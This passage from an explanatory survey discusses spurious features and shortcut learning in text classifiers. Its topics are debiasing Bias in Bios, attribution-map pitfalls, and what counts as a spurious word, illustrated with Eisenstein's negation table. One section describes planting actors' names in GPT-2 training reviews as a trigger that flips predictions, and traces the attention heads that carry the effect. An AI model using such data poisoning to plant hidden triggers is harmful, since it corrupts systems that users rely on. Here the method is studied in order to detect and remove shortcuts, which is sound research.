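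A larger model does not make the task harder, though. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique of the removal method, argues that classifying these biographies is easy. A new classifier trained on the skewed data with gender-related words deleted reached 92.7% on balanced biographies, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on balanced data. The comparison used a different language model and a single training run, so the small advantage may be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that most of the shortcut was in words such as "she" and "her", which an ordinary heatmap over the text might also have revealed.

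Deleting those words requires someone to know that gender is the problem. The main argument for inspecting internal features is still that it doesn't require this knowledge. A harder test would use a shortcut that is spread over many words and that the inspectors have not been told about.

Shan and Mueller, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared two ways of choosing internal features to remove from Gemma-2-9B: by attribution and by correlation. Removing the features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise which group a name belongs to. A model can therefore represent a person's gender without that representation leading to a stereotyped answer.

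### Following an actor's name through GPT-2

Eshuijs and colleagues, who planted actors' names in film reviews, also varied how reliably the names predicted the label. With names in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every test review that contained the actor linked to the opposite label. When each name was in 0.1% of the reviews and only 80% of those had the label linked to the name, inserting the wrong actor still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

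To find the part of the network responsible, they gave it a review with a random name and copied in some of its activations from the same review with the negative actor's name. They copied only activations on a route from the first layer to a few attention heads near the end of the network. If that route carries the shortcut, the output should move as if the review contained the actor's name.

Replacing the random name with the actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 83.1% to 63.5%. Copying only the selected activations lowered it to 72.1%, a little over half that drop. The heads responded to the name and pushed the output towards a label before the network had processed the rest of the review.

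Switching off these heads removed most of the shortcut's effect but changed accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than one point, so the heads matter mainly for the shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining effect may come from later heads that take over when others are switched off.

Their attribution method builds on these heads, and the position of its highlights can mislead. In reviews that naturally contained the rating "4/10", the method gave more credit to "10" than to "4". GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can't interpret the 4 as a low rating until it reaches the 10. A reader of the map might think that the 10 made the review negative, although "9/10" contains it too.

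Eshuijs and colleagues could also have used the range of frequencies to test for false alarms, because the attribution a name receives should shrink as its effect on the output shrinks, but they did not.

### What "spurious" means for a word

Actors' names are easy to classify as spurious, and *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives similar examples. "Spielberg" goes with positive reviews because critics like many of Steven Spielberg's films, but unlike "wonderful", the name does not express an opinion. Two people who sorted such words into spurious and genuine agreed on 96% of them. The size of a word's influence on the classifier did not indicate which kind it was. In a simple classifier with visible weights, "seagal", from the actor Steven Seagal, counted more strongly against a film than "failure" did.

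Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers use "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. Some, like punctuation in a review, are irrelevant to the sentiment, and a classifier should ignore them. Others, like the negation word "not", can't determine the label alone because their effect depends on the surrounding words, but a classifier still needs them to label the text correctly.

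Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows with a small artificial language that a word's correlation with the label and its effect on the label can come apart in both directions. Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" leaves the sentiment unchanged. The reverse happens if a dataset contains these four sentences equally often:

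| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive |
| The pizza was not delicious | Negative |
| The pizza was disappointing | Negative |
| The pizza was not disappointing | Positive |

Half of the sentences with "not" are positive, as are half of those without it, so the word is uncorrelated with the label. The same is true of "delicious". Yet adding or removing "not" always reverses the sentiment. The words combine like the two fair coins in Martin and Haufe's example.

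Eisenstein was responding to a proposal that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in language tasks, because context can change what any word means. But such correlations disappear only if the data are perfectly balanced, as in the table, and in real text almost every word, including "delicious", will correlate somewhat with the label. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task, such as knowing that a film's cast should not decide whether a review is positive.

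A highlighted negation is harder to interpret than a highlighted watermark or hospital tag. Erasing a hospital tag never changes the patient's diagnosis, so a classifier that responds to the tag has a shortcut. But a good classifier should respond to "not", because deleting it often changes the correct label. Given the premise "The man is asleep" and the hypothesis "The man is not asleep", one classifier might answer "contradiction" based on the meaning of both sentences. Another might give that answer whenever the input contains a negation, and a heatmap that highlights "not" would be correct for both classifiers.

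Researchers can tell these classifiers apart by removing the negation while keeping the meaning, as Ravuru and Srivastava tried to do. Another way is to keep the negation and change the premise to "The man is awake", so that the hypothesis follows from it. The classifier with the shortcut will still answer "contradiction".
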